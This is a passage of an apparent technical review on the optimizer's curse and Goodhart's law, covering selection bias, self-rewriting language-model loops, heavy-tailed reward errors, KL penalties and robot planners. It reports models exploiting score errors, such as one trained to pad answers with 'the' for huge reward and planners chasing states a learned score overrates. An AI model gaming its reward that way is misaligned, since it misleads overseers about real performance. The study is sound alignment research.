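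The evaluation method is common. Bastani and colleagues examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that estimate a model, use it to optimise a decision and report the improvement. Of these, 53 calculated the improvement from a model's predictions, and 35 used the same model that had made the decision. The most common justification, cited in 25 papers, was the model's predictive accuracy.

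The simulation proves that the method can show a large gain where none exists, but it doesn't prove that the reported gains were false. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the real data from the United States. Past assignments there were close to random, so some refugees happened to go to the city that the algorithm would have chosen. Their employment gives an estimate that needs no predictive model.

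About 34% of refugees in the data from the group's original 2018 study had found work. The estimated gain from better assignment was 13.2 percentage points with the predictive model and 14.2 with a model-free method. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse had not produced the original result. That is a fair reading of the central estimates, which stayed similar across several methods. But few refugees happened to go to the recommended city, so the 95% interval for the model-free estimate is wide, from −0.4 to 28.8 points. This comparison alone could not exclude a substantial overstatement.

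Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models avoided the curse because they shrink predictions towards the average. Bastani and colleagues suggest that the same kind of shrinkage may cause imaginary gains. Both can be right, because the effect depends on whether shrinkage lowers the predictions that the optimiser chooses. Finding out which had happened required the real outcomes.

### Systems that select their own improvements

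*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model writes four new versions, and a program tests them on a small set of questions and keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current version. The score here is a measured success rate, so its error comes mainly from the small number of questions.

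Hu and Tang derive how much the best version's measured gain overstates its real gain when each round uses fresh questions:

overstatement = κ × s × (1 − h)

Here s is the standard deviation of the measured gains within a round, h is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the average maximum of one standard Gaussian draw per version, which is 1.03 for four versions and 1.77 for 16. Suppose the real gains have a standard deviation of 3 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 6. Then s is 6.7 and h is 0.2. With four versions, the one with the highest measured gain appears to beat the average version by 6.9 points on average, of which 1.4 are real and 5.5 are overstatement.

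Keeping only apparent improvements adds a further bias. If a single new version is truly 5 points worse than the current one and the noise is 5 points, it looks like an improvement 16% of the time, and its measured gain is then too high by an average of 7.6 points. Such cases matter because most rewrites were harmful. After the first round, only 4–39% of new versions improved on the current one, depending on the setting.

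Hu and Tang registered their hypotheses before running the main experiment, which covered four combinations of model and task with eight runs each. The programs reused the same questions in each round, as most such systems do. With 16 questions, the final score was 13–20 points higher than accuracy on 600 questions that were not used for selection. With 256 questions, the difference was 1–5 points.

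They found similar results with GEPA, a program that evolves instructions for language models. On a question-classification task with 16 validation questions, its validation score rose by 38.8 points and its real accuracy by 19.2. On a banking task, the validation score rose by 18.8 points and real accuracy by 1.2. The real improvement on the first task was still large, though about half what the validation score showed, while on the second it was close to zero.

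### How far a Bayesian correction helps

Smith and Winkler propose stating in advance how true values are likely to vary and how noisy each estimate is, then choosing the option with the highest posterior mean. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, calls this solution rather straightforward but notes that it requires understanding the uncertainty in both the estimates and the true values. If the assumptions about variation and noise are correct, the method works completely, because posterior means give the right expected value after selection and handle both outside options and unequal noise.

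Readers of Muehlhauser's essay pointed out that they had not been told which prior to use. One also objected that the corrected values are themselves estimates and could also be wrong. Chris Smith argues in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic because people cannot express all their uncertainty as precise probabilities. This objection is weaker for a planner that has made thousands of similar choices, because its designers can estimate the prior and the noise from data. It remains serious if those data come mainly from ordinary proposals.

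The correction depends heavily on the noise among the highest scores. Suppose a proposal scores 3.55, a sure alternative is worth 2.5, and true values again have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the proposal's posterior mean is 2.84 and the planner should take it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the posterior mean is 1.77 and the planner should take the alternative. If a designer assumed a standard deviation of 1 when it was really 2.8, an understatement as large as the worst in the drawer experiments, they would calculate 1.77 when the correct posterior mean was about 0.4.

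Shrinkage can fail completely when errors are systematic. In Bastani and colleagues' treatment example, an analyst might estimate the noise from the line's typical error of 0.06. Shrinkage would then lower the prediction at full strength from 0.995 to about 0.98, but the real benefit is zero. The formula also assumes Gaussian errors. If very large errors are more common than a Gaussian distribution implies, a fixed proportional correction is too weak for the highest scores.

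Hu and Tang's experiments support the correction for single choices more than for whole runs. When they estimated the noise from a run's own records, shrinkage brought the winners' average measured advantage to within 0.6 points of the real one, compared with 5.0 points without shrinkage. But their formula overstated how reliable the measurements were in settings where a few rewrites were disastrous, because it assumes real differences are Gaussian.

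They also tested a Bayesian rule for deciding which rewrites to keep, with a prior taken from pilot runs. With 16 questions, the systems that used the rule finished 2.1 points below those that kept every apparent improvement (95% interval from 4.3 points below to 0.1 above). The rule did significantly worse on mathematics problems, where its prior came from a single pilot run.

Fresh measurements corrected the reported gains more reliably. Hu and Tang scored the first and the current instructions on 64 questions the system had never used for selection, which took about a tenth of the resources the search used. The new scores removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error was still as large as many of the gains, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

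## When large errors take over the top of the score

If very large score errors are more common than a Gaussian distribution implies, a very high score may carry almost no information about true value.

### What a very high score implies

Most of the calculations below make the strong assumption that the score error is independent of the true value, so good and bad options are equally likely to receive any given error.

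Suppose again that true values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the errors follow the same distribution, the best guess of the true value is half the score, as before, so it is 5 for a score of 10. If the errors instead follow Student's t with three degrees of freedom, the best guess is only about 0.4 for a score of 10 and about 0.2 for a score of 20.

| Score | Average true value with Gaussian error | Average true value with Student-t error |
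|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With Student-t error, the average true value peaks at about 1.0, near a score of 3, and then falls as the score rises.

This happens because a huge error becomes the more likely explanation of a huge score. An option could score 10 with a value of 5 and an error of 5, or with a value of 0 and an error of 10. With Gaussian error, the first combination is about 70 billion times as likely as the second, because a Gaussian makes one very large deviation far rarer than two moderate ones. With Student-t error, an error of 10 is only about 14 times rarer than an error of 5, while a value of 5 is still about 270,000 times rarer than a value of 0, so the second combination is about 20,000 times as likely as the first.

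Gui and colleagues express this through the slope of the error distribution, the rate at which the logarithm of its density falls as the error grows. For a unit Gaussian, the slope at an error of size x is x, so each further unit of error is harder to explain than the last. For Student's t with ν degrees of freedom, it is

(ν + 1)x / (ν + x²)

With ν = 3, this slope is 0.39 at x = 10 and 0.20 at x = 20. When true values are standard Gaussian, these slopes are close to the average true values in the table, because nearly all of a very high score is error.

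Very high scores are also much more common when errors have heavy tails. A score of 10 or more would occur about once in 1.3 trillion options if the error were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, but about once in 900 with Student-t error. The top-scoring option among 1,000 is therefore worth only about 0.35 on average with Student-t error, compared with 2.29 with the Gaussian. This is partly because the Student-t error has a larger standard deviation, 1.73, but with Gaussian error of that size the average would still be 1.62.

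### How the error tail limits a search

Gui and colleagues assume that true value is bounded and that the error is independent of it. They prove that what an extreme score implies then depends on whether the slope grows without limit, settles at a constant or falls to zero.

In this example, half the answers are correct (value 1) and half are incorrect (value 0). The table gives the share of correct answers at each score. The last column is for the earlier Gaussian example, in which the errors depend on value, with a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 2 for incorrect ones.

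| Score | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student-t error | Gaussian error, noisier for incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% | 2% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 73% | 60% | nearly 0% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 73% | 55% | nearly 0% |

With independent Gaussian error, the slope keeps growing and the share of correct answers approaches 100%. With Laplace error, the slope is constant because the distribution falls off exponentially on both sides. At the Laplace scale of 1 used here, a correct answer is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as an incorrect one to reach any given score above 1, so higher scores add no information about which answers are correct. With Student-t error, the slope falls to zero and the share falls back to 50%, the success rate of a random pick.

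As N grows, the results of best-of-N follow the same patterns. They keep improving if the error is Gaussian, level off if it is Laplace, and eventually return to the average of all proposals if it is heavy-tailed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error distribution determines the outcome. They calculate the plateau when true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow an exponential distribution. Their formula puts the plateau at a true value of 0.90 if the errors average 0.1, but at 0.58 if they average 1, which is only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from a random pick.

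When the errors have heavy tails, the best N depends mainly on how heavy the tails are. Gui and colleagues calculated the best N assuming that correct and incorrect answers are equally common and that the errors follow a Student-t distribution. It was 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and 22 to 24 with five. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changed these numbers, although it reduced what the search could gain.

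They also find that search is safe for every possible mix of true values exactly when the slope never decreases as the error grows. In that case, a higher score never implies a lower average value, and a larger N never hurts. If the slope decreases anywhere, then for some mix of two values, a higher score implies a lower average value.

Heavy-tailed errors matter in a large enough search even if they are rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has a heavy-tailed error and the rest have Gaussian ones. As the search grows, nearly every top score comes from an answer with a heavy-tailed error, and the true quality of the chosen answer falls back to the average.

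### Noise that is largest for bad options

Search can also end below the average when the errors have no heavy tail, as the last column of the table shows. To score 5, an incorrect answer needs an error 2.5 times its standard deviation, while a correct answer needs one 4 times its own. At that score, the wider spread of errors on incorrect answers outweighs the one-point advantage of correct answers.

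Gui and colleagues prove a general version for Gaussian errors whose standard deviation depends on true value. As N grows, the true value of the chosen option approaches whichever value has the noisiest scores. If that value is below average, searching many options does worse than choosing at random, even though the errors average zero at every value.

Larger noise at extreme values does not cause this by itself. In one set of simulations, Gui and colleagues made the noise proportional to the size of the true value, positive or negative. The best and worst options were then equally noisy, and search caused no decline.

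The harmful case may arise when a planner considers unfamiliar actions, whose scores are probably noisier. In many tasks, most unfamiliar actions are also worse than ordinary ones, because ordinary actions come from people or programs that already do the task fairly well.

Suppose 90% of a planner's proposals are familiar, with a true value of 1 and Gaussian score errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 10% are unfamiliar, with a true value of 0 and score errors with a standard deviation of 2. A random pick has an average true value of 0.9. With 256 proposals, an unfamiliar one scores highest roughly 95% of the time, so the planner's choice has an average true value of less than 0.1.

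This argument is plausible, but it does not show how often planners face such a pattern. The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) supports part of it, arguing that more complicated or more heavily optimised plans are harder to evaluate, so the errors in evaluating them should vary more. But the post also argues that the true values of such plans should vary more, and notes that some very good plans are easy to evaluate, such as formal proofs that a computer can check. The danger depends on errors varying more for bad options than for good ones, and unfamiliarity alone does not guarantee that.

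### When the decline appears in simulations

Gui and colleagues tested these predictions in 162 synthetic settings, which combined three distributions of true value, nine kinds of error and six levels of correlation between score and value. For each setting, they simulated 20,000 sets of 512 candidates. They found a statistically supported decline in 69 of the 162 settings.

The clearest test comes from the 54 settings with evenly spread true values, which satisfy the theorem's assumption that value is bounded. Student-t errors with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom produced a decline at all six correlations. Gaussian errors never did, and Laplace errors levelled off. Student-t errors with 30 degrees of freedom produced no decline, although in theory one must come eventually. Their tail is so close to Gaussian that the return to the average happens only beyond N = 512.

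With a more accurate score, the decline began at a larger N and was smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the best N from 12 to 32. The loss between the best N and N = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and value, can be counterproductive. At ρ = 0.95, this rule of thumb sets the limit at the top third. But in the simulations with the heaviest tail, average true value kept improving up to N = 32, where the winner typically comes from the top 3%. The rule is far too cautious for that case, and it is unnecessary when errors are independent and Gaussian.

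Twelve further settings used Gaussian noise whose standard deviation varied with an option's value. In six of them, the worst options were the noisiest, with a standard deviation about seven times that of the best. Results declined in four of these six, and in the most severe case the search ended up doing worse than a random pick. In another of the four, the score still ordered 83% of pairs correctly. In the six settings where the best options were the noisiest, results were best at N = 512.

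### High scores at almost no KL cost

Developers use a KL penalty in training to keep a model close to its starting point and so limit how much it can exploit score errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this fails for heavy-tailed scores. For any heavy-tailed score distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

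The proof raises the probability of a few extreme scores. Choose a high threshold t, raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t, and scale down the other probabilities to compensate. The mean rises by at least about c, because a share c/t of outcomes now scores more than t. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) × ln(1 / P(score > t))

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks towards zero as t increases while the gain remains.

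Take a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, in which the probability of exceeding x is 1/x² for any x above 1. A score above 10,000 has a probability of one in 100 million. Raising that probability to 0.001 adds about 20 to the mean, since scores above 10,000 average 20,000. The KL divergence from the original distribution is only about 0.01 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural), compared with 0.64 for choosing the best of four answers. The same divergence can raise the mean of a unit Gaussian by at most 0.15.

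Raising the probability of a score above one million to 0.00001 produces the same gain with an even smaller divergence, about 0.00015 nats.

If true value has a light tail, a tiny KL divergence can change its mean only slightly. A model could then have an enormous average score but almost the same average true value as before training. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation has achieved nothing, not necessarily that the result is a disaster.

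The argument carries over to language models because a model can write any text one token at a time, and the score depends only on the finished text. The argument doesn't require value and error to be independent. But it proves only that such models exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, the score and the KL divergence are more likely to both grow without limit. They think the bad outcome is likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, because making rare errors more extreme then raises the average score without increasing the KL divergence.

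They also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true value of the ideal trained model without limit if value and error are independent, both have light tails, and value has no upper limit.

To test whether training can find the failure, Kwa and colleagues added an artificial heavy-tailed error to a real reward model's score, based on how often the word "the" appeared. They treated the original score as the true value and trained a one-billion-parameter language model on the sum, with a fixed KL target. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it filled its answers with the word, and the score passed one billion. Kwa and colleagues note that limiting the size of rewards would have prevented this, so the experiment does not imply that ordinary training will fail.

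### Selecting everything above a threshold

The error tail matters in settings without KL divergence too. Kwa and colleagues also analyse a planner that picks at random among options scoring above a threshold t. They assume that value and error are independent. If the error has a heavy tail of a common, well-behaved kind and the tail of the values is sufficiently lighter, the average true value of the accepted options approaches the average of all options as t rises.

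The proof uses the fact that a heavy tail is nearly flat far from the centre. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 and errors follow the Pareto distribution above. To pass, an option worth 0 needs an error above 1,000, and an option worth 3 needs one above 997. The second option is only 0.6% more likely to pass. With unit Gaussian errors and a threshold of 10, the option worth 3 is about 170 billion times as likely to pass as the option worth 0. Most of the proof shows that options with very large true values are too rare to change the average.

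If the errors have lighter tails than any exponential distribution and true values have no upper limit, raising the threshold instead increases the average true value without limit.

The tail of the true values therefore matters too. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers the case where value and error are both heavy-tailed. A huge score then usually comes almost entirely from one or the other, and each is equally likely if their tails are the same. If the tail of value is sufficiently heavier, the options with the highest scores are excellent. In a field where a few options are worth far more than the rest, a long upper tail of scores could be a good sign.

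Kwa and colleagues checked the theory by simulating best-of-N up to N = 65,536, with values that varied more than most of the errors. True value rose throughout with Gaussian errors. With lognormal or Student-t errors, it rose at first, then usually began to fall around N = 100 to 1,000. Best-of-N never produced a clear gain with errors from the Lévy distribution, which has a tail so heavy that its mean is not finite.

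### Measurements of two reward models in 2024

Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with seven billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 2 7B-chat.

The smaller model's scores on random tokens were close to Gaussian, and so were Starling's scores on the written texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the written texts because a trained language model is a more realistic starting point than random tokens.

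Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, the researchers also ran a program that searches for token sequences with high scores. The best sequence it found for Starling scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. Llama was so unlikely to write this sequence that making it do so 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. In the Pareto example, by contrast, large gains required almost no divergence.

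The measurements are consistent with light tails, but they cannot rule out rare large errors. If Starling badly overrated one text in 100,000, a sample of 16,000 texts would have only about a 15% chance of including one of them. The search program covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Both models are small and old by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about the scores that planners use today.

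The measurements are also of scores rather than the errors that the theorems concern. Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors, since heavy-tailed errors would have to cancel almost exactly with heavy-tailed values for the scores to look light-tailed. This argument is reasonable for the size of the errors, but finding out whether the errors are larger for bad answers would require measuring true value as well as scores.

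A score on texts of limited length can't strictly have a heavy tail, because the number of possible texts is finite and so there is a highest score. The theorems about limits therefore apply only approximately, over the range of scores that a search can reach. If errors are heavy-tailed across that range, the predicted decline can occur long before a planner reaches the highest score.

### When errors depend on true value

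The assumption that errors are independent of true value is the one most likely to fail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that training against small reward models eventually lowered true value, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those experiments depended on true value, though they say heavy tails may also have gone undetected.

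A counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows how little the errors need to depend on true value for large errors to take over. True values are standard Gaussian. Options worth between −1 and 1 receive a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others receive no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. But among options that score above 5, those worth between −1 and 1 outnumber those worth more than 5 by about 19,000 to 1, and the average true value is only about 0.36. As the threshold rises, this average approaches 1, not zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because the noisy options worth nearly 1 need the smallest errors to pass. With independent Gaussian errors, the average would instead rise without limit.

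A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* makes the broader objection that a score often tracks value in the conditions people chose it for but not elsewhere, which independent noise describes poorly. For example, smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with more lifeless copies of people than real ones.

Some dependence between true value and error is harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, study values and errors that are jointly Gaussian and correlated. If values vary more than errors, average true value rises without limit as the score threshold rises. In this Gaussian case, average true value is a linear function of the score, so any score that correlates positively with true value overall remains useful at its highest values.

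The correlation between score and value among the highest-scoring options falls towards zero as that group narrows, even though search continues to help. When the score is the sum of a value and an error that are independent unit Gaussians, the correlation is 0.71 over all options but 0.30 among the top 1%. Those top options still have an average true value of about 1.9, compared with 0 for all options. A weak correlation among the top-scoring options is therefore not evidence that search has become harmful.

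With other kinds of dependence, errors with a lighter tail can lead to worse choices. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which true values follow an exponential distribution with minimum 0 and average 1, and low-value options tend to receive the largest errors. Selecting for high scores then drives true value down toward its minimum. If the probability of an error above x falls as 1/x², options that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001. If it falls as 1/x³, a lighter tail, the average is about 0.000001, because an error that large is then an even stronger sign that the option is worthless.

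If true value has no lower limit, the harm can be unlimited too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a case where the errors have the same mean and variance at every true value, but a heavier tail at worse values. The average true value of the selected actions then falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. So measuring the mean and variance of the error, even at every level of true value, is not enough to show that a search is safe.

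### Bounding the score

Developers can limit each answer's score to a fixed range, which stops a model from reaching a high average during training through rare, extreme scores. If every score lies between 0 and 1, moving 0.001 of the probability to the highest-scoring answers can raise the average by at most 0.001. Kwa and colleagues point out that limiting only the average score doesn't solve the problem, because a model can still reach that limit through rare, extreme scores with almost no KL divergence.

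For best-of-N, the effect depends on how the developer limits the score. A smooth function that squeezes all scores into a range keeps their order, so best-of-N picks the same answer. Clipping replaces every score above a cap with the cap itself, which creates ties. If the planner breaks ties at random, a large search picks at random among all answers that scored at or above the cap.

Capping the score can help when errors have heavy tails. In the example where correct and incorrect answers are equally common and errors follow a Student-t distribution, a very large search picks a correct answer about half the time. A cap at 2 raises this to about 74%, because most answers above the cap score only slightly above 2, and those scores are better evidence of quality than extreme ones.

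Clipping helps less when the scores of incorrect answers are noisier. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 2 for incorrect ones, a large search with a cap at 4 picks a correct answer only about 6% of the time. A cap at 1 raises this to 62%, so the developer would need to know where the score stops being reliable to choose the cap.

Bounding can also discard real information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading program whose profits and losses are themselves heavy-tailed. If its developer clips the rewards, the program is rewarded no more for a huge gain than for a moderate one, and penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for an ordinary one.

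## Experiments with planners that search against a learned score

In a simulator, researchers can execute the plans a planner rejected as well as the one it chose, so they can compare score with true value for every proposal. Most direct evidence about planners therefore comes from simulated robots.

### Harder search on walkers and a robot arm

Bakshi and Bose also ran their planner on several tasks besides the drawer. In two of them, a simulated walker, either the two-legged HalfCheetah or the one-legged Hopper, has to move forward. In two others, a robot arm slides a plate to a target or opens a window. As in the drawer task, the planner varies a default motion from a *cloned policy*, a network trained to copy recorded behaviour.

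The comparisons used to train the scores came from three sources. For the walkers, crowd workers labelled 2,000 pairs of clips, and their labels agreed with the true ranking on 73% of pairs for HalfCheetah and 64% for Hopper. For the arm, a program generated up to 2,000 deliberately noisy labels, which agreed with the true ranking on 86–88% of pairs. The two researchers also labelled several hundred arm clips without knowing which clip was better.

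In the main experiments, the planner used the simulator's exact physics to predict the result of each plan, so any errors came from the score. As a control, the researchers ran the same planner with a perfect score, the simulator's own measure of progress. The table gives the true return, the true value added up over an episode.

| Task and training comparisons | Cloned policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, perfect score |
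|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 generated labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 2,000 generated labels | 898 | 899 | 948 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 generated labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |
| Plate, 2,000 generated labels | 1,111 | 977 | 319 | 1,139 |

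In six of the seven rows, hard search with the learned score did worse than both gentle search and the cloned policy. The largest drop was on the drawer task with human labels, where hard search never opened the drawer in 20 runs. Its return of 216 was 76% below the cloned policy's.

Running the search with a perfect score shows how much of this loss came from the learned score. On HalfCheetah, the drawer and the plate, hard search with a perfect score beat the cloned policy, so the search itself was sound. On Hopper, hard search lost to the cloned policy even with a perfect score. The robot usually fell over before the episode ended, and the planner often could not predict the fall because it looks only 20 steps ahead. The Hopper result is therefore weak evidence about learned scores.

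More labels solved the problem on the drawer but not on the plate. Bakshi and Bose estimate that search on the drawer starts to help at about 1,200 generated labels. On the plate, hard search did slightly worse with 2,000 labels than with 500.

### How far search can go before it does harm

Bakshi and Bose derive a formula for the effect of a small amount of search on a single choice. Let ρ be the correlation between learned score and true value across the proposals, and σ the standard deviation of true value across them. For gentle search, the expected gain in true value over a random proposal is approximately

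√2 × ρ × σ × √KL

where KL is the divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. At a KL divergence of 0.5, the gain is simply ρσ. A score with a correlation of 0.66 then gains about two thirds of a standard deviation, while one with a correlation of 0.07 gains almost nothing. The formula's predictions came within 6% of the measured effect in 11 of 13 settings.

For harder search, they prove that lowering the temperature raises the expected true value exactly as long as score and true value remain positively correlated *under the planner's current weights*. As the temperature falls, those weights concentrate on fewer, higher-scored plans. The correlation among these plans can turn negative even if the correlation across all the proposals is positive.

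Over whole episodes, true return on each task followed a curve of the form a√KL − b·KL fairly closely. The walkers did best at KL divergences of about 1.4 and 1.0. Averaging the best 61 or 94 of a planner's 256 proposals equally would give the same divergences, so the walkers did best with quite weak search. On the drawer and the plate with 500 labels, even the weakest search lowered the return.

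One reason is that the proposals are worse than the cloned policy's plan, which they are made from by adding noise. On the tasks where search did harm, this noise lowered the plan's true value by between 0.7 and 2.2 standard deviations. A planner that averages all 256 variants cancels most of the noise, and on the drawer task it scored 852, close to the cloned policy's 898. A planner that executes only the top-scored variant keeps that variant's noise, so it has to choose well enough to make up for the lost value.

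On the window task, the noise caused a loss of only 0.33 standard deviations, while selecting by score gained 0.7 to 1.0. Hard search raised the return with every number of labels tested, from 295 without search to between 375 and 392. Most of the states the arm reached were unlike the training data even without search, so unfamiliar states alone do not make a score unsafe to search against.

### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

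The 500-label drawer score had a held-out accuracy of 88%, but its correlation with true value on the planner's proposals was 0.07. By contrast, the Hopper score's step-by-step correlation with true reward was only 0.08 on the labelled data, but its correlation on the proposals was 0.66. Across the 13 settings, Bakshi and Bose found no relation between the held-out checks and the correlation on proposals.

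The two tests require the score to make different distinctions. The labelled arm clips came from runs with noise ranging from none to heavy, so many pairs contained one clearly better clip. The planner's 256 proposals all start from the same position and vary the same motion. A score can learn to recognise a clumsy run without learning which of two similar reaches will catch the handle.

The human labels illustrate this best. One researcher's labels agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs the researcher could decide, and the scores trained on them had the highest held-out accuracy, 97%. The test was small, since only 10% of each network's 300 pairs were held out. It was also easy, because a pair marked "can't tell" has no preferred clip for the score to match.

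The researcher had marked 55 of the 300 pairs as undecided, and Bakshi and Bose tested whether those pairs explained the failure. When they replaced all the labels with the true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Removing 55 random pairs gave the same result. But when they removed the 55 undecided pairs and put the rest in the true order, hard search never opened the drawer. The planner needed the order of the close pairs, which a person could not judge.

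The difference between 6 and 0 openings in 10 runs is unlikely to be due to chance, although each condition used only five trained networks. But human labels did better than generated ones on the plate, where hard search scored 1,066 with human labels and 499 with generated labels for the same pairs.

### Two ways for the search to fail

Bakshi and Bose distinguish two patterns of failure by using the learned score to rate the episodes the robot executed. In both patterns, true return falls as the planner searches harder. The score's rating of the executed episodes rises in the first pattern and falls in the second.

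The drawer with generated labels shows the first pattern. In one recorded run, the arm lifted its hand into a corner that the training data did not cover and stayed there. The network gave this position a high score, so the search had succeeded by that measure. Bakshi and Bose conclude that the planner was finding states whose scores were too high.

On the plate, and on the drawer with human labels, executed episodes scored lower under hard search than under gentle search. At every step the planner chose a plan with a high score, but the predicted benefit did not appear after it executed the first action and planned again. In a recorded run with human labels, the arm repeatedly pulled at the air about 10 centimetres in front of the handle. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the optimizer's curse in a chain of choices, where each new plan's high score is partly due to error.

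Their measurements support this interpretation better for the plate than for the drawer. On the plate, the plans chosen by hard search were truly better than the average proposal over their 20 steps, and the loss came from what happened afterwards. On the drawer with human labels, the chosen plans were worse than the average proposal even over their 20 steps, by a total of 373 points per episode. In that case the score misordered the plans themselves, which would do harm even without replanning. Bakshi and Bose present both patterns as their interpretation of the results, not as proven mechanisms.

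Episodes could still go badly when the planner's choices were good on average. The researchers examined single choices at states along the cloned policy's normal path. Hard search improved true value on average in at least 10 of the 13 settings, but at the worst state in each setting it lowered true value by between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations. A planner that chooses 150 times per episode has many chances to reach such a state. In every setting with a loss except HalfCheetah, hard search also led the robot to states where the score ranked proposals less accurately than it did on the normal path.

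### Other planners and other scores

Best-of-N failed in the same way. Bakshi and Bose generated N noisy copies of the cloned policy's next action and executed the one that a learned verifier scored highest. A single noisy action gave a return of 755 on the drawer and 878 on the plate. With a verifier trained on 500 generated pairs, choosing among 16 actions lowered these returns to 530 and 375, and the plate return had already fallen at N = 4. With 2,000 pairs, selection beat a single noisy action at every N tested. The single action contains the same noise as the candidates, so this comparison isolates the effect of selecting by the verifier's score.

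The results also held when the planner predicted motion with networks trained on recorded data instead of exact physics. Hard search with a perfect score still beat the cloned policy, reaching a return of 688 on HalfCheetah and 1,013 on the drawer. With the learned scores, harder search lowered the return from 377 to 255 on HalfCheetah and from 842 to 650 on the drawer.

These results also do not depend on the score's access to exact positions. A network that scored camera images ordered 87% of held-out drawer pairs correctly, almost the same as the original. Hard search with this network opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs.

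Bakshi and Bose also tried the cross-entropy method, the same kind of round-by-round search that Zhang and Li's planners use. It was the best planner with a perfect score but the worst with a learned one, when its return on the plate was between 68 and 79 and it never completed the task.

These effects are large compared with the variation between runs, but the evidence is narrow. Every task is simulated and the scoring networks are small. The human labels cover only two tasks and come from the two researchers themselves. Most results average ten runs from five trained networks. Button-pressing and two robot-hand tasks gave null or limiting results, so harm from search is common in these experiments but far from universal. Bakshi and Bose also found that the planner opened the drawer in every run when it used a more cautious search rule, calibrated on 100 pairs of its own proposals ranked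 by true value.

### World models that succeed with a weak final ranking

Bakshi and Bose trained their own scores on few labels, while Zhang and Li tested planners that other researchers had released, with world models trained on recorded trajectories. Zhang and Li tested the models JEPA-WM and DINO-WM on a maze, on pushing a T-shaped block (Push-T), and on passing through a door in a wall. They tested only JEPA-WM on a fourth task, in which a robot arm reaches past a wall.

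To measure the ranking, they ran a small search of five rounds with 64 candidates each and executed the candidates. The table gives the results for the maze and the other tasks in what they call *normalised regret*, which runs from 0 (the best available candidate) to 1 (no better than a random pick).

| Task (JEPA-WM) | First-round candidates | Last-round candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.39 | 0.61 |
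| Push-T | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Door in a wall | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Robot arm | 0.34 | 0.94 |

The results for DINO-WM were similar on the three tasks it covered. On Push-T, regret rose between the first and last rounds much as it did on the maze, but it hardly changed on the door task. On the robot arm, the score was almost useless for choosing among the planner's final candidates, although none of them reached the goal. Zhang and Li also scored action sequences recorded in the arm's training data. Among these, the top-scored sequence was about twice as far from the best one as a randomly picked sequence was. The top-scored sequence never succeeded, although at least one sequence did in 26% of episodes.

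The source of the error differed between tasks. Zhang and Li replaced the predicted result of each candidate with an image of its actual result and scored it with the same distance measure. On the maze, this cut the last-round regret from 0.61 to 0.06, so most of the error came from predicting the motion. On Push-T, the regret fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so the score would be poor even with perfect prediction, because the distance between image vectors did not track success on that task.

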